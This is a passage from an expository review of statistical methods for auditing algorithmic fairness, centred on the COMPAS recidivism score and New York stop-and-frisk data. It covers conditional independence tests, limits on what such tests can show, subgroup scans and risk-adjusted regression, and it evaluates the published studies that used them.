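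Lai and Guan (2024), in *Flexible Fairness Learning via Inverse Conditional Permutation*, test separation by shuffling. When race is the only attribute and the outcome is yes-or-no, the auditor can shuffle race among the people who reoffended and, separately, among those who did not. Auditing race, age and income together is harder because the auditor must estimate how all three vary jointly with the outcome. Lai and Guan avoid this by estimating the outcome from the attributes, which is an ordinary prediction problem. They find plausible rearrangements of the outcomes and apply the reverse of each to the attributes, which gives the same attribute-outcome pairs as rearranging the outcomes.

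The p-value is the number of extreme shuffles plus one, divided by the total number of shuffles plus one. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, so it is never zero.

### Condor

Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, combined several of these ideas in a method called Condor. It is for auditors who have a ranking of people, their covariates and their protected attributes, but cannot run the system that produced the ranking. Condor works as follows:

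1. Calculate the similarity of every pair of people in covariates, protected attributes and rank.
2. Remove the part that the covariates predict. If K is the n × n table of similarities in covariates, this means multiplying each of the other two tables on both sides by I − K(K + nεI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small smoothing constant, 0.001 by default.
3. Convert the remaining similarities into distances, and centre them so that only relative distances matter.
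4. Calculate the distance correlation, a number from 0 to 1 that is high when pairs who are far apart in protected attributes are also far apart in rank.
5. Run the conditional randomization test with 1,000 redraws to get a p-value.

The distance correlation depends on the scale and variance of each dataset, so an auditor cannot use it to say that one system is more biased than another.

Ferrara and colleagues compared Condor with KCI, a nearest-neighbour estimate of conditional mutual information, and partial distance correlation, which adjusts distances for the covariates without the kernel step. They first simulated 1,000 people at a time and ranked them by

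(1 − β) × covariate part + β × protected part + noise,

so that β sets how much the protected attributes directly affect the ranking. Condor gave high p-values when β was 0 and low or borderline ones otherwise. Conditional mutual information did about as well. KCI sometimes rejected conditional independence when β was 0, and partial distance correlation rejected it almost everywhere.

These results favour Condor, but they do not establish how often it raises a false alarm, because Ferrara and colleagues report p-values rather than rejection rates over many repeated datasets. They also criticise KCI for its behaviour at one extreme of a second setting, γ, which controls how closely the covariates follow the protected attributes. They describe the simulation as making the two unrelated at γ = 1, but when they discuss the results, they say that γ = 1 makes the covariates contain all the information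 in the protected attributes. The correct verdict differs between the two cases, so this criticism carries little weight.

The next experiment used the covariates of 6,172 people from Broward, but not their scores. Ferrara and colleagues trained one model to predict the dataset's outcome from nine covariates and another to predict it from the protected attributes, then mixed the two predictions with the same formula. As β rose, Condor, KCI and partial distance correlation all rejected conditional independence more firmly, while conditional mutual information did not respond correctly. When random noise replaced the protected attribute, Condor correctly did not reject conditional independence, but KCI and partial distance correlation did. This is a serious failure because noise is the easiest case for a test. It may come from how these two tests calculate their p-values, since neither used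 the conditional randomization test.

The same experiment suggests that all four methods have limited power. Ferrara and colleagues report that none of the methods found that the protected attributes influenced the ranking in the Broward data when β was below 0.5, and they count this as correct. But the ranking used these attributes directly whenever β was above 0. Race and sex predict reoffending weakly, so at low β they probably moved few people far in the ranking, though an auditor would still want to know that they were used.

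For the final run, Ferrara and colleagues ranked people in five real datasets by each dataset's "target" column. Most protected attributes showed no influence, and the only direct influence they name is race, in a dataset on income. This is not evidence that COMPAS is fair, because the paper does not establish that they audited the COMPAS score with Condor. They describe the Broward task as ranking people by likelihood of recidivism but never name the column. In most machine-learning studies of this file, the target is whether the person reoffended. Ranking by that column would not test Northpointe's score and would leave thousands of ties. Finding no influence for race would be surprising with either column, because both COMPAS scores and recorded reoffending differ clearly by race in the Broward file.

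Condor is also slow on large datasets. Each redraw multiplies n × n tables, which takes time proportional to n³, so going from 1,000 people to 6,172 multiplies the work by about 235. The income dataset has 48,842 people, so one similarity table has 2.4 billion entries. Ferrara and colleagues suggest standard approximations that replace the full table with a much smaller one, which would make such audits practical but somewhat less precise.

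### The Shah-Peters theorem

Better methods cannot remove the risk of error altogether. Shah and Peters proved that when the covariates are continuous, a test that limits false alarms to 5% for every possible population cannot detect any violation more than 5% of the time. In symbols, for any sample size and any level α:

if P(reject) ≤ α whenever S ⊥ A | X holds, then P(reject) ≤ α whenever it fails.

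An auditor could do as well by ignoring the data and rolling a twenty-sided die.

The proof encodes the score in the covariates. Suppose a lender's scores depend on both income and race, and a test detects this. Now imagine a second population in which each applicant's score is written into the far decimal places of their income, so that an income of 41,250 with a score of 7 becomes 41,250.0000000007. Income now determines the score exactly, so race adds nothing and conditional independence holds. But the numbers are almost identical to those in the first population, so the test still rejects conditional independence, this time wrongly. If a test is sensitive enough to detect the change, the score can be placed in later decimal places.

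The theorem holds at every sample size, so collecting more data does not help. It also holds whether or not the score and the protected attribute are continuous. Tests of unconditional independence avoid this problem because an auditor can shuffle A across the whole sample and get an exact p-value.

The theorem does not apply to discrete covariates. Shah and Peters point out that an auditor can test within each stratum in that case. The Broward file records age in whole years and priors as a count, so these covariates are, strictly speaking, discrete. But they form thousands of combinations, and strata that contain only one race contribute nothing to a stratified test such as Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel, which therefore loses power. An auditor who merges strata to regain power has to assume that the people in them are alike.

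Assumptions make useful tests possible by ruling out implausible populations, such as one in which the tenth decimal of an income determines a credit score. The generalised covariance measure requires little more than predictions of S and A from X that are accurate enough for the product of their mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. This holds if the typical error of each prediction more than halves whenever the sample grows 16-fold. With one covariate, this is possible for any curve whose slope is bounded. With more covariates, the relationships have to be smoother. The auditor's task is then prediction, where it is easier to judge whether a method suits the data.

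Condor depends on similar assumptions. Ferrara and colleagues prove that its distance correlation tends to zero under conditional independence, but they assume that the residuals converge to their true values.

Shah and Peters also simulated what happens when an assumption fails. They let S and A follow the same wavy curve of a single covariate, each with its own random noise, so that conditional independence held. With 100, 1,000 or 10,000 observations, they could find a curve wavy enough to push the false alarm rate above 5%. The prediction method could not fit the curve closely, so both residuals still contained part of it and were correlated. Other tests fail on these examples for a similar reason.

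### False alarms from a poor model

The same thing can happen with ordinary data. Suppose an auditor controls for age with a single band from 25 to 45, as ProPublica did. In this invented example, half the people in the band are under 35. This younger half is 60% black and has an average score of 5.5, while the older half is 40% black and has an average score of 4.5. Within each half, black and white defendants have the same distribution of scores, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

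The score is therefore conditionally independent of race given age. But an auditor who knows only the age band predicts a score of 5.0 and a 50% chance of being black for every defendant. Both predictions are too low for the younger half and too high for the older half, so the residuals are correlated, and black defendants appear to score 0.2 points higher than comparable white defendants. The table shows how often the generalised covariance measure would reject conditional independence at the 5% level.

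| People in the band | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 100 | 8% |
| 500 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 34% |
| 5,000 | 93% |

More data makes this error worse, because the false gap stays the same size while chance variation shrinks. A very small p-value therefore shows that something in the model is wrong, possibly the way it describes age.

A logistic regression with the same age band and a conditional randomization test that redrew race from the band alone would both have the same problem. The randomization test would fail because its artificial races would be unrelated to age within the band, whereas real race is related to it. Using exact age would solve the problem here. In general, residual methods give some protection because an error in one prediction does little harm if the other is accurate. If the auditor in the example had predicted race correctly from age, the average product of the residuals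 would have been zero even with the poor prediction of the score.

### Sample size

Even when the model is correct, the test can be wrong, and how often depends on the number of people in the sample. Suppose that 40% of white defendants have the higher-risk label, and that the sample has equally many black defendants who match the white defendants on every covariate. The table gives the power of a standard two-sided test at the 5% level to detect gaps of different sizes between the two groups' rates.

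| People in each group | 1-point gap | 5-point gap | 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 11% | 30% |
| 400 | 6% | 30% | 82% |
| 2,500 | 11% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 100,000 | over 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With 100 people in each group, the test would miss a 10-point gap in seven audits out of ten, so a pass in a small county is much weaker evidence that there is no gap than a pass at a national bank.

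In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, which includes the Condor paper, Ferrara (2026) proposes choosing the method by group size. Large groups get a Wald test, which divides the estimated gap by its standard error. Small groups get a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with prior assumptions and does not rely on the bell curve. The approach also identifies a "no-power zone", where there are too few data to reject fairness. Reporting this zone helps an auditor avoid presenting a lack of data as evidence of fairness.

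A different remedy for large samples is to decide in advance how big a gap matters. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2024) builds this tolerance into its tests. To flag a group, the auditor tests whether its disparity is greater than, say, 5 percentage points, so a one-point gap does not count however large the sample is.

Auditors can also reverse the burden of proof by certifying a group only if they can show that its disparity is below the tolerance. A small sample then leads to no certificate instead of a pass, but many acceptable groups fail to get one. In one simulation, 100 observations were enough to certify 15% of the acceptable groups, and 1,600 were enough to certify 71%. The guarantee against false certificates holds only for large samples. In another simulation, Cherian and Candès set the chance of issuing any false certificate at 10%, but the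 actual rate was 17% with 400 observations and fell to 9.5% only with 1,600.

### Searching many subgroups

An auditor can check every combination of race, sex and age to find a problem that affects only young women or only older men, but each check adds a chance of a false alarm. If an auditor ran 48 independent tests at the 5% level on a system with no disparities, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 91%.

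One solution is to limit the chance of any false alarm, most simply by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so that each of the 48 needs a p-value below about 0.001. This makes real disparities in small groups very hard to find. Cherian and Candès prefer a looser standard, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. They estimate the uncertainty of each group's disparity with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data with replacement and recalculates the disparity in each. They then sort the groups by p-value, from smallest to largest. For a false discovery rate of 10% among 48 groups, they find the last group whose p-value is no more than 0.10 × its position / 48, and flag that group and all those before it.

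Cherian and Candès applied this procedure to 6,781 people in ProPublica's data to find groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above the average. They give the number of groups as 48 in one place and 58 in another. Among black defendants, the procedure flagged mainly the younger groups. It also flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, whatever their race. The racial disparity that ProPublica reported is therefore partly a disparity by age, though this analysis does not directly compare black and white defendants of the same age.

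Cherian and Candès also examined positive predictive value, the measure Northpointe preferred. They found with 90% confidence that black defendants labeled higher-risk were at least 1.9 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants with the same label. Only women, women under 25 and white women under 25 had a predictive value more than 5 percentage points below the average, which supports ProPublica's observation that the score overstated women's risk. The sample is larger than the 6,216 people left in the two-year file after Barenstein's correction, so it probably still includes some of the extra reoffenders the correction removed, which would distort these predictive values.

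*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) presents Conditional Bias Scan, a method that searches for the worst-affected subgroup instead of testing a fixed list. It also holds the covariates X fixed. For separation it tests S ⊥ A | Y, X, the same claim that ProPublica's regression tests, and for sufficiency it tests Y ⊥ A | S, X.

In the version for false positives, the scan takes the people who did not reoffend and estimates how likely each black defendant would be to have the higher-risk label if race made no difference. It learns this from the other defendants, giving more weight to those whose covariates are typical of black defendants. Someone whose covariates imply an 80% chance of being black counts 16 times as much as someone with a 20% chance. The scan then looks for the subgroup whose actual labels differ most from these expectations,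 as measured by

F = largest value over q of Σ [label × log q − log(1 − p + qp)],

where p is a person's expected chance of the label, the label is 1 or 0, and q is the factor by which the subgroup's odds exceed expectation. If 100 people each have an expected chance of 20% and 40 of them have the label, q is 2.7 and F is 10.5. With 4 out of 10, q is the same but F is only 1.0, because chance could more easily produce the result.

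There are too many subgroups to score one by one, so the scan improves a subgroup one covariate at a time. A mathematical shortcut means that, for a covariate with four values, it needs to check at most 7 of the 15 possible sets. The scan repeats the search from hundreds of random starting points. Searching this many subgroups can produce a high F by chance, so Boxer and colleagues compare the highest F in the real data with the highest F that the same search finds in artificial data without bias.

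In the Broward data, the separation scan identified black men as the affected subgroup. Among men who did not reoffend, 44% of black defendants and 19% of others had the higher-risk label, compared with 42% and 20% for both sexes together. The sufficiency scans found no significant subgroup of black defendants who reoffended less than comparable people with the same score or label. Like the simple counts, the scans therefore found a disparity against black defendants under separation but not under sufficiency.

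The age results are newer. Among people who did not reoffend, defendants under 25 charged with felonies had the largest excess of higher-risk labels compared with older defendants. The sufficiency scan found the opposite problem among men with up to five priors. At similar scores, those aged 25 and over reoffended less often than those under 25, so the score overstated the older men's risk relative to the younger men's, even though it was well calibrated between the two age groups as a whole.

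A separation scan, like the simple error counts, can flag a subgroup whose risk the score predicts accurately. It did so in simulations where Boxer and colleagues raised a subgroup's true and predicted risk by the same amount. The sufficiency scan of the full predictions did not flag the subgroup.

Conditional Bias Scan is also vulnerable to the kind of error in the age-band example. Its correction for searching does not protect it from a bad estimate of what to expect without bias, and Boxer and colleagues used logistic regressions to make those estimates for the Broward audit. They argue that the estimates are adequate partly because the results agree with earlier studies of COMPAS. This is weak support, since several of those studies used similar regressions on the same data and could share the same mistakes.

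## Does the racial gap in COMPAS scores survive better adjustment?

ProPublica's three broad age bands may have created some of the racial gap that its regression found. Black defendants in Broward were younger, with a median age at assessment of 27, compared with 33 for white defendants. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that ProPublica mishandled age and that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history. Later studies using different methods do not all agree.

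### The age curve

COMPAS first calculates a raw score, which can take any value, and then converts it to a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparison with a local population. Northpointe's guide gives this formula for the raw violence score, in which each w is an undisclosed weight:

−w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance.

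The last three terms are subscales, which Northpointe calculates from groups of questions. The general score combines the two ages with subscales for criminal involvement, vocation and education, and substance abuse. Rudin and colleagues could work out all four criminal involvement items from public records, but none of the 12 items on vocation and education or the 10 on substance abuse.

Missing items can bias an ordinary regression. If young defendants are more often unemployed, for example, and the regression omits employment, its estimate of the effect of age will include part of the effect of unemployment. Rudin and colleagues avoided this by using only the lowest raw score at each age. They assumed that the formula adds up separate contributions, and that everything except current age and age at first arrest can only raise the score. The lowest-scoring 30-year-old should then be someone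 first arrested at 30 whose subscales are all zero, so that age alone determines the score. The lower edge of a plot of scores against age therefore shows how much age contributes.

That edge is a curve, whereas the guide's formula, taken literally, would make it a straight line. In the general score, each extra year of age lowers the raw score by 0.056 points up to about age 33, by 0.033 points from there to 50, and by 0.021 points after that. The violence score falls much faster at first, by 0.205 points a year until about age 22.

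In the 2018 preprint of the same article, Rudin, Wang and Coker refitted the curve with at most 150 people of each age, and it hardly changed. They checked this because there were more young defendants, and a larger group is more likely to include an unusually low score, which could have produced the curve. At many ages, several people also had exactly the same lowest score, as one would expect if that score was the minimum the formula allows.

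### What ProPublica's age bands left out

The preprint criticises ProPublica for assuming that the score depends on age in a straight line. This is a mistake, because ProPublica used three age bands, which the preprint's own table reproduces. The published article instead objects that the bands are too broad, especially for younger defendants, and this objection is sound. The curves show how much the raw score can differ through age alone between two people in the same band:

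| ProPublica's band | Ages compared | General score | Violence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 18 and 24 | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| 25 to 45 | 25 and 45 | 0.87 | 1.09 |
| Over 45 | 46 and 65 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

These differences are large compared with the typical error of about 0.5 points in the best model that Rudin and colleagues built for the rest of the general score.

The broad age bands probably inflated ProPublica's race coefficient of 0.477, but they are unlikely to have created all of it. If the typical defendants in the three bands were 22, 33 and 53 years old, ProPublica's age coefficients imply that the log-odds of a higher-risk label fall by roughly 0.09 per year of age in the middle band. To produce a coefficient of 0.477 through age alone, black defendants would have to be about five years younger than white defendants in the same band with the same record. The median ages of all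 black and white defendants differ by six years, but part of that difference is between bands, and ProPublica did adjust for that part.

Rudin and colleagues also reran ProPublica's regression on data they had processed themselves. They measured age on the day of the assessment and left out anyone with less than two years of later records, which avoids two of the errors that Barenstein found in ProPublica's data. With the same age bands and 5,759 people, the race coefficient was 0.521 (standard error 0.072), or an odds ratio of 1.68. This is slightly above ProPublica's 1.61, so those two errors do not explain the racial gap.

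Age explains part of the gap in error rates. The preprint tests a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger and nobody else. Its false positive rate is about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants. The gap for COMPAS in ProPublica's counts is about twice as large, at 21 points, although Rudin and colleagues write in their abstract that such a model is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition.

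### Predicting the score with and without race

Rudin and colleagues next subtracted the age curve from each person's raw score and trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder from the criminal involvement items, age and age at first arrest. They trained each model once with race and once without it. If race or something closely related to it matters to the score, the models with race should predict better. The table gives the preprint's root mean square errors, which measure the typical size of a prediction error, for the general score. The published figures differ from these by no more than 0.002.

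| Model | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.572 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.520 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.522 | 0.514 |

Rudin and colleagues saw little difference between the columns. They hypothesised that the COMPAS score depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

A small gain in accuracy is not the same as conditional independence, though. Suppose half the defendants are black, and that their remainders are on average 0.21 points higher than those of other defendants with the same recorded facts. A model without race predicts a value midway between the two groups, so it is about 0.107 points too low for one and too high for the other. Errors combine as squares, so if the error with race is 0.562, the error without it is

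√(0.562² + 0.107²) = 0.572.

Both figures are for the linear model. A gap of 0.21 points is about the difference on the age curve between defendants under 33 who are four years apart in age. It looks negligible in the table because the 22 questionnaire items are missing, which makes every prediction poor whether or not race is included.

The gain is also far too large to be due to chance. If the linear model used about as many people as the rerun regression, the chi-square statistic for adding race would be roughly 200. With five race coefficients, it would exceed 11 by chance only 5% of the time. Even with 1,000 people, the p-value would be about one in a million. On these figures, an auditor would reject S ⊥ A | X, where S is the raw score and X is the recorded age and criminal history.

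Another comparison in the preprint supports the same conclusion. To check that they had removed the effect of age, Rudin and colleagues trained the models with and without age. Leaving out age raised the linear model's error from 0.562 to 0.565, and leaving out race raised it to 0.572. For boosted trees, the error rose from 0.506 to 0.512 without age and to 0.520 without race. In both cases, race made more difference than any remaining effect of age.

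They also found, by the same standard of accuracy, that the score depends only weakly on criminal history. That would be surprising in a recidivism score, especially since Northpointe's guide lists criminal involvement as an input. The result suggests either that their measures of criminal history were poor or that this kind of comparison makes real inputs look unimportant. Poor measures could create a racial gap, just as noisy records of productivity can create a false pay gap.

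### Assumptions about a secret formula

The age curve is reliable only if, at most ages, someone in the data scores zero on every subscale. Rudin and colleagues could confirm this for criminal involvement and partly for violence and noncompliance, but not for employment, education or substance abuse. If every 19-year-old in the data had scored some points for lack of work experience, for example, the lower edge at that age would be too high. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses.

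Their conclusion about race depends less on the curve than the article suggests. Boosted trees can learn almost any curve, and these models had age as an input, so they could correct for a wrong curve. Missing variables are a more serious problem, because the race comparison, unlike the curve, relies entirely on the recorded ones. Rudin and colleagues reject earlier attempts to explain COMPAS from ProPublica's variables because so many inputs were missing, and that objection also applies to their comparison. A formula without race could still produce the gain in the table if race is a proxy for the missing answers, such as those on school grades, suspensions, current employment and how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage.

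### Northpointe's answer

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe in 2020. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), a rejoinder by Rudin and colleagues, quotes and answers them. Jackson and Mendoza objected that the critics had mistaken "a clearly informal description" of how age is used for a technical one, and that the guide was not the place to discuss how Northpointe transforms its variables. Rudin and colleagues pointed out that the description is an equation. They also took the reply as a sign that Northpointe may transform age nonlinearly, as they had conjectured. On age, then, the reply supports the reconstruction more than it undermines it.

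Two other objections are stronger. Jackson and Mendoza noted that the models without age still included age at first arrest, which is related to age, so comparing models with and without age is a weak test of whether the curve had captured all of age's effect. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had found no dependence on age at first arrest by itself, but that variable could still act as a proxy for age.

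Jackson and Mendoza also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the article had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with arrests, the plot of scores against criminal involvement showed a somewhat clearer lower edge. They accepted that better records might reveal how the score depends on criminal history. Their finding that the score depends only weakly on criminal history was therefore at least partly a result of how they had measured that history. The racial comparison used the same measures, so it also needs to be repeated with arrests.

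Northpointe also objected to the statement that COMPAS is based on 137 variables. The company had already made this complaint about a different article. In equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, it explained that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs and do not predict recidivism. Rudin and colleagues agreed that the violence score uses at most 26 of them. Their list of subscales gives the same number for the general score, plus the two ages. That leaves the 22 items on work, education and substance abuse, along with errors in the recorded data, as possible sources of the racial gap in the general score.

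Jackson and Mendoza also wrote that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and scoring process. Rudin and colleagues replied that defendants do not have this access. According to the rejoinder, Northpointe was trying to make the model public under a patent, which would let outsiders check the formula.

### How much an imitation of COMPAS must rely on race

Many formulas can imitate a secret score about equally well, and they may differ in whether they use race. Rudin, Aaron Fisher and Francesca Dominici addressed this problem in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2019). As Rudin and colleagues describe it, the three considered all models that closely approximate COMPAS and looked for those that depend most and least on race.

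They measured reliance by shuffling the values of some variables among the defendants, then dividing the model's error after the shuffle by its error before. A value of 1 means the model does not rely on those variables, and 2 means shuffling them doubles its error. Among the models that imitated COMPAS nearly as well as the best one, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. Reliance on age, prior offences and charge together ranged from 1.77 to 3.61.

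The two ranges do not overlap, so every good imitation relied more on age and criminal record than on race and sex. The lower limit of 1.00 means that a good imitation need not use race and sex at all. But at the upper limit, scrambling those two variables raises another good imitation's error by 56%. The data therefore do not determine how much COMPAS itself relies on race or its proxies.

The lower limit does not show conditional independence either, because it depends on how much extra error a model may have and still count as a good imitation. A model without race that is 2% less accurate may fall within that tolerance, even though a loss of that size can reflect a clear racial gap, as in the linear model above. The measure also combines race with sex, so it cannot give a separate range for race.

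### Sensitivity indices

In *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021) used an engineering technique for finding which inputs most affect a computer model's output. A sensitivity index runs from 0, for a variable with no influence on the output, to 1, for a variable that determines it. The team calculated Cramér-von Mises indices, which reflect the whole distribution of scores, from data on 7,214 defendants.

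Their "independent" index measures what a variable adds once all the others are known, so for race it should be zero if S ⊥ A | X, where X contains every other variable. One way to estimate it is to match each person with the most similar other person, first on the other variables alone and then on those variables and race. If the second match's score is no closer to the person's own than the first match's score, race adds nothing.

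The independent index for race was zero, but so was the index for every other variable, including age and prior offences. Bénesse and colleagues concluded that COMPAS does not rely on any single variable. More likely, the method missed real effects. Northpointe's formula includes age, and both ProPublica's regression and the reconstructed curve show that scores fall with age. If the index cannot detect the effect of age, its zero for race is weak evidence that race adds nothing. The index may miss effects because variables overlap. If two variables carry the same information, each adds nothing once the other is known.

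Bénesse and colleagues also calculated ordinary indices, which do not hold the other variables fixed, and concluded from them that COMPAS makes virtually no use of gender and ethnicity, in contrast to age and prior offences. But these indices measure shares of variation, and a large gap between groups can account for a small share. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 62% of one and 38% of the other score above some cut-off. Group membership then accounts for less than 6% of the variation in who scores above it, despite a gap of 24 percentage points.

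Race did influence the difference between the COMPAS prediction and what defendants later did. Bénesse and colleagues presented this as the same bias that ProPublica had reported. But the result concerns the size of the errors, which can vary by race even when a score depends only on legitimate covariates.

### Bounds on causal effects

The studies above measure associations. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) instead divides the racial gap into direct, indirect and spurious effects. A direct effect is a change in the score caused by race itself, an indirect effect passes through something that race influences, such as a criminal record, and a spurious effect comes from a common cause of race and the score. Observational data are usually consistent with many values of these effects, so the researchers calculated a range for each.

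The researchers reduced every variable to two values: black or not, over 30 or not, more than two priors or not, and a score above 5 or not. They used an algorithm that searches for conditional independences to generate possible causal diagrams, then chose one using background knowledge. They then drew 4,000 samples of the hidden factors and relationships that could have produced the data. The ranges below cover the middle 95% of the results, in percentage points.

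| | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (black, compared with others) | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Age (over 30, compared with younger) | 3.3 to 45.1 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
| Sex (men, compared with women) | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

The columns are related by

raw gap = spurious effect + indirect effect − direct effect.

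The direct effect has a minus sign because the researchers measured it in the opposite direction. For age, it is the change in the chance of a high score if people over 30 were younger.

The zeros for race follow from the diagram that the researchers chose and are not estimates. The diagram has no causal path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects had to be zero before the researchers drew any samples. The formula then assigns the entire raw gap to the spurious effect, and the range of 23.5 to 27.7 points is the raw gap of 25.4 with some uncertainty around it. The result for race therefore does not show how much of the gap remains after adjustment for age or criminal history.

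The diagram is also open to question. Race has no indirect effect only if it does not influence the score through the number of priors. But if police arrest black men more often for the same drug offences, as the survey evidence suggests, race does affect the score this way, and some of the gap listed as spurious is indirect. The researchers warn that their findings depend on the diagram and that another discovery algorithm could produce a slightly different one.

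They do not regard the spurious effect as harmless. If the hidden common cause were a defendant's postal code, a score that used or inferred it could still disadvantage black defendants. The diagram does allow a direct effect of age, but without stronger assumptions, the data can only place that effect somewhere between 3 and 45 points.

### Conflicting findings and different questions

ProPublica, Rudin and colleagues, and Bénesse and colleagues all asked whether race is associated with the score among people with similar recorded facts, although ProPublica also held later reoffending fixed. ProPublica's finding of a clear association conflicts with the independent index from Bénesse and colleagues, which showed none. The index is less credible because it also showed no effect of age.

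ProPublica and Rudin and colleagues disagree mostly about the word "weak". Adding race to Rudin and colleagues' models improves the predictions only slightly, but by more than chance can explain, and their rerun of ProPublica's regression gives almost the same coefficient. They are right to criticize the age bands, but race still improves predictions in the models that use exact age, so the recorded facts they used do not explain all of the racial gap. None of these studies gives a confidence interval for the black-white gap after adjusting for exact age and for arrests counted as Northpointe counts them, so its size remains uncertain.

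The other results concern different questions. A model can imitate COMPAS well without using race even if similar black and white defendants receive different scores. A direct effect of zero would also be consistent with ProPublica's coefficient, since the formula has no race input and the gap could come from the questions on work, education and substance abuse. The data cannot show whether an auditor should also adjust for the answers to those questions.

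## Which differences between people may an audit adjust for?

The size of a measured disparity can depend on which differences the auditor adjusts for. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) analyzes 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 57% of the black pedestrians they stopped and 44% of the white ones, so the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for black pedestrians. Adjusting for everything the officers had recorded before the frisk reduced the odds ratio to 1.2 in a regression, while adjusting only for the estimated chance of finding a weapon raised it to about 2.

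### Too few covariates, or too many

Omitted-variable bias is a misleading gap between groups that appears when an auditor fails to adjust for a relevant covariate. Included-variable bias occurs when an auditor hides a disparity by adjusting for a covariate that should not excuse it. To illustrate both, suppose a company considers 200 black and 200 white workers for promotion. It promotes half of those who hold a certain certificate and a tenth of those who do not, regardless of race.

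| | Black workers | Promoted | White workers | Promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With certificate | 50 | 25 (50%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Without certificate | 150 | 15 (10%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| All | 200 | 40 (20%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |

Suppose the job is welding and the certificate is a welding qualification. Among promoted workers, 80% of those with the certificate do the new job well, compared with 30% of those without it. An auditor who does not adjust for the certificate will report a 10-point racial gap that the company can justify, which is an example of omitted-variable bias.

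Now suppose the certificate is a high school diploma, and 60% of promoted workers do the job well whether or not they have one. The company is favouring white workers through a requirement that serves no purpose, but an auditor who adjusts for the diploma will report no disparity. This error is called included-variable bias. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court found a similar requirement illegal because a diploma did not indicate better performance and black employees were much less likely to have one (Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, 2024, *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*).

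The counts in the table are the same in both versions, so no test that uses only race, certificates and promotions can distinguish them. The auditor also needs to know how well people did the job.

### Adjusting for estimated risk alone

Risk-adjusted regression, the method that Jung and colleagues propose, uses the outcome to decide how much each covariate should count. It has three steps:

1. Use all the recorded covariates to predict the outcome that the decision is meant to depend on. For a frisk, this is whether the officer would find a weapon.
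2. Compare the groups' decisions, adjusting only for that predicted risk, r:

   log-odds of a frisk = θ₀ + θ₁ × group + θ₂ × log[r / (1 − r)].

3. Check how much an unrecorded factor could change θ₁.

In the welding version of the example, predicted performance is 80% or 30% depending on the certificate, so adjusting for predicted performance removes the gap. In the diploma version, predicted performance is 60% for everyone, so adjusting for it leaves the full 10-point gap.

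The New York regression with every covariate gave a low figure partly because it controlled for entries such as "furtive movements", which were correlated with race but poorly predicted whether someone had a weapon. The risk-adjusted figure was higher than even the raw figure because the white pedestrians whom officers stopped were more likely to be armed. An estimated 2.7% of them had a weapon, compared with 1.7% of the Hispanic and 1.5% of the black pedestrians who were stopped.

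To test risk-adjusted regression on data where the true disparity was known, Jung and colleagues simulated 10 million stops. The simulated officers never considered race but did respond to circumstances that had little to do with weapons. Among people at equal risk, black pedestrians still had 1.6 times the odds of being frisked. The regression that adjusted for every covariate showed similar frisk rates for all groups, which was correct as a measure of the direct use of race but did not reveal this disparity. Risk-adjusted regression estimated the disparity almost exactly.

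The risk model can learn only from people whom officers frisked, because nobody knows whether the others were carrying weapons. If officers chose people who gave suspicious answers, and those people were armed more often, the model will overstate the risk of the people they didn't frisk. Jung and colleagues therefore allowed for an unrecorded factor that could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Black and Hispanic pedestrians were still more likely to be frisked than white pedestrians at the same risk. A single adjusted figure can hide a reversal between groups. Among low-risk pedestrians, officers frisked Hispanic people more often than black people, but among high-risk pedestrians they frisked black people more often.

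Grossman and colleagues applied the method to about 1.5 million police stops in California in 2022. They too found that officers searched black and Hispanic people considerably more often than white people of comparable risk.

Applying the test to COMPAS would be harder because a recorded new offence depends partly on whom the police arrest, whereas an officer who searches someone either finds a weapon or does not. A model trained on arrests would assign higher risk to people who are policed more heavily, and the test would not detect the same error in a score. The auditor would also have to decide whether the risk model may include race. Grossman and colleagues think this is permissible in principle, since race may be a proxy for unrecorded facts about risk, but warn that it could hide discrimination by a decision-maker who uses race in the same way.

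### Prior arrests, employment and neighbourhood

Some covariates contain information about risk and also reflect past discrimination. Prior arrests are the clearest example in Broward, since a long record can reflect persistent offending, closer policing or both.

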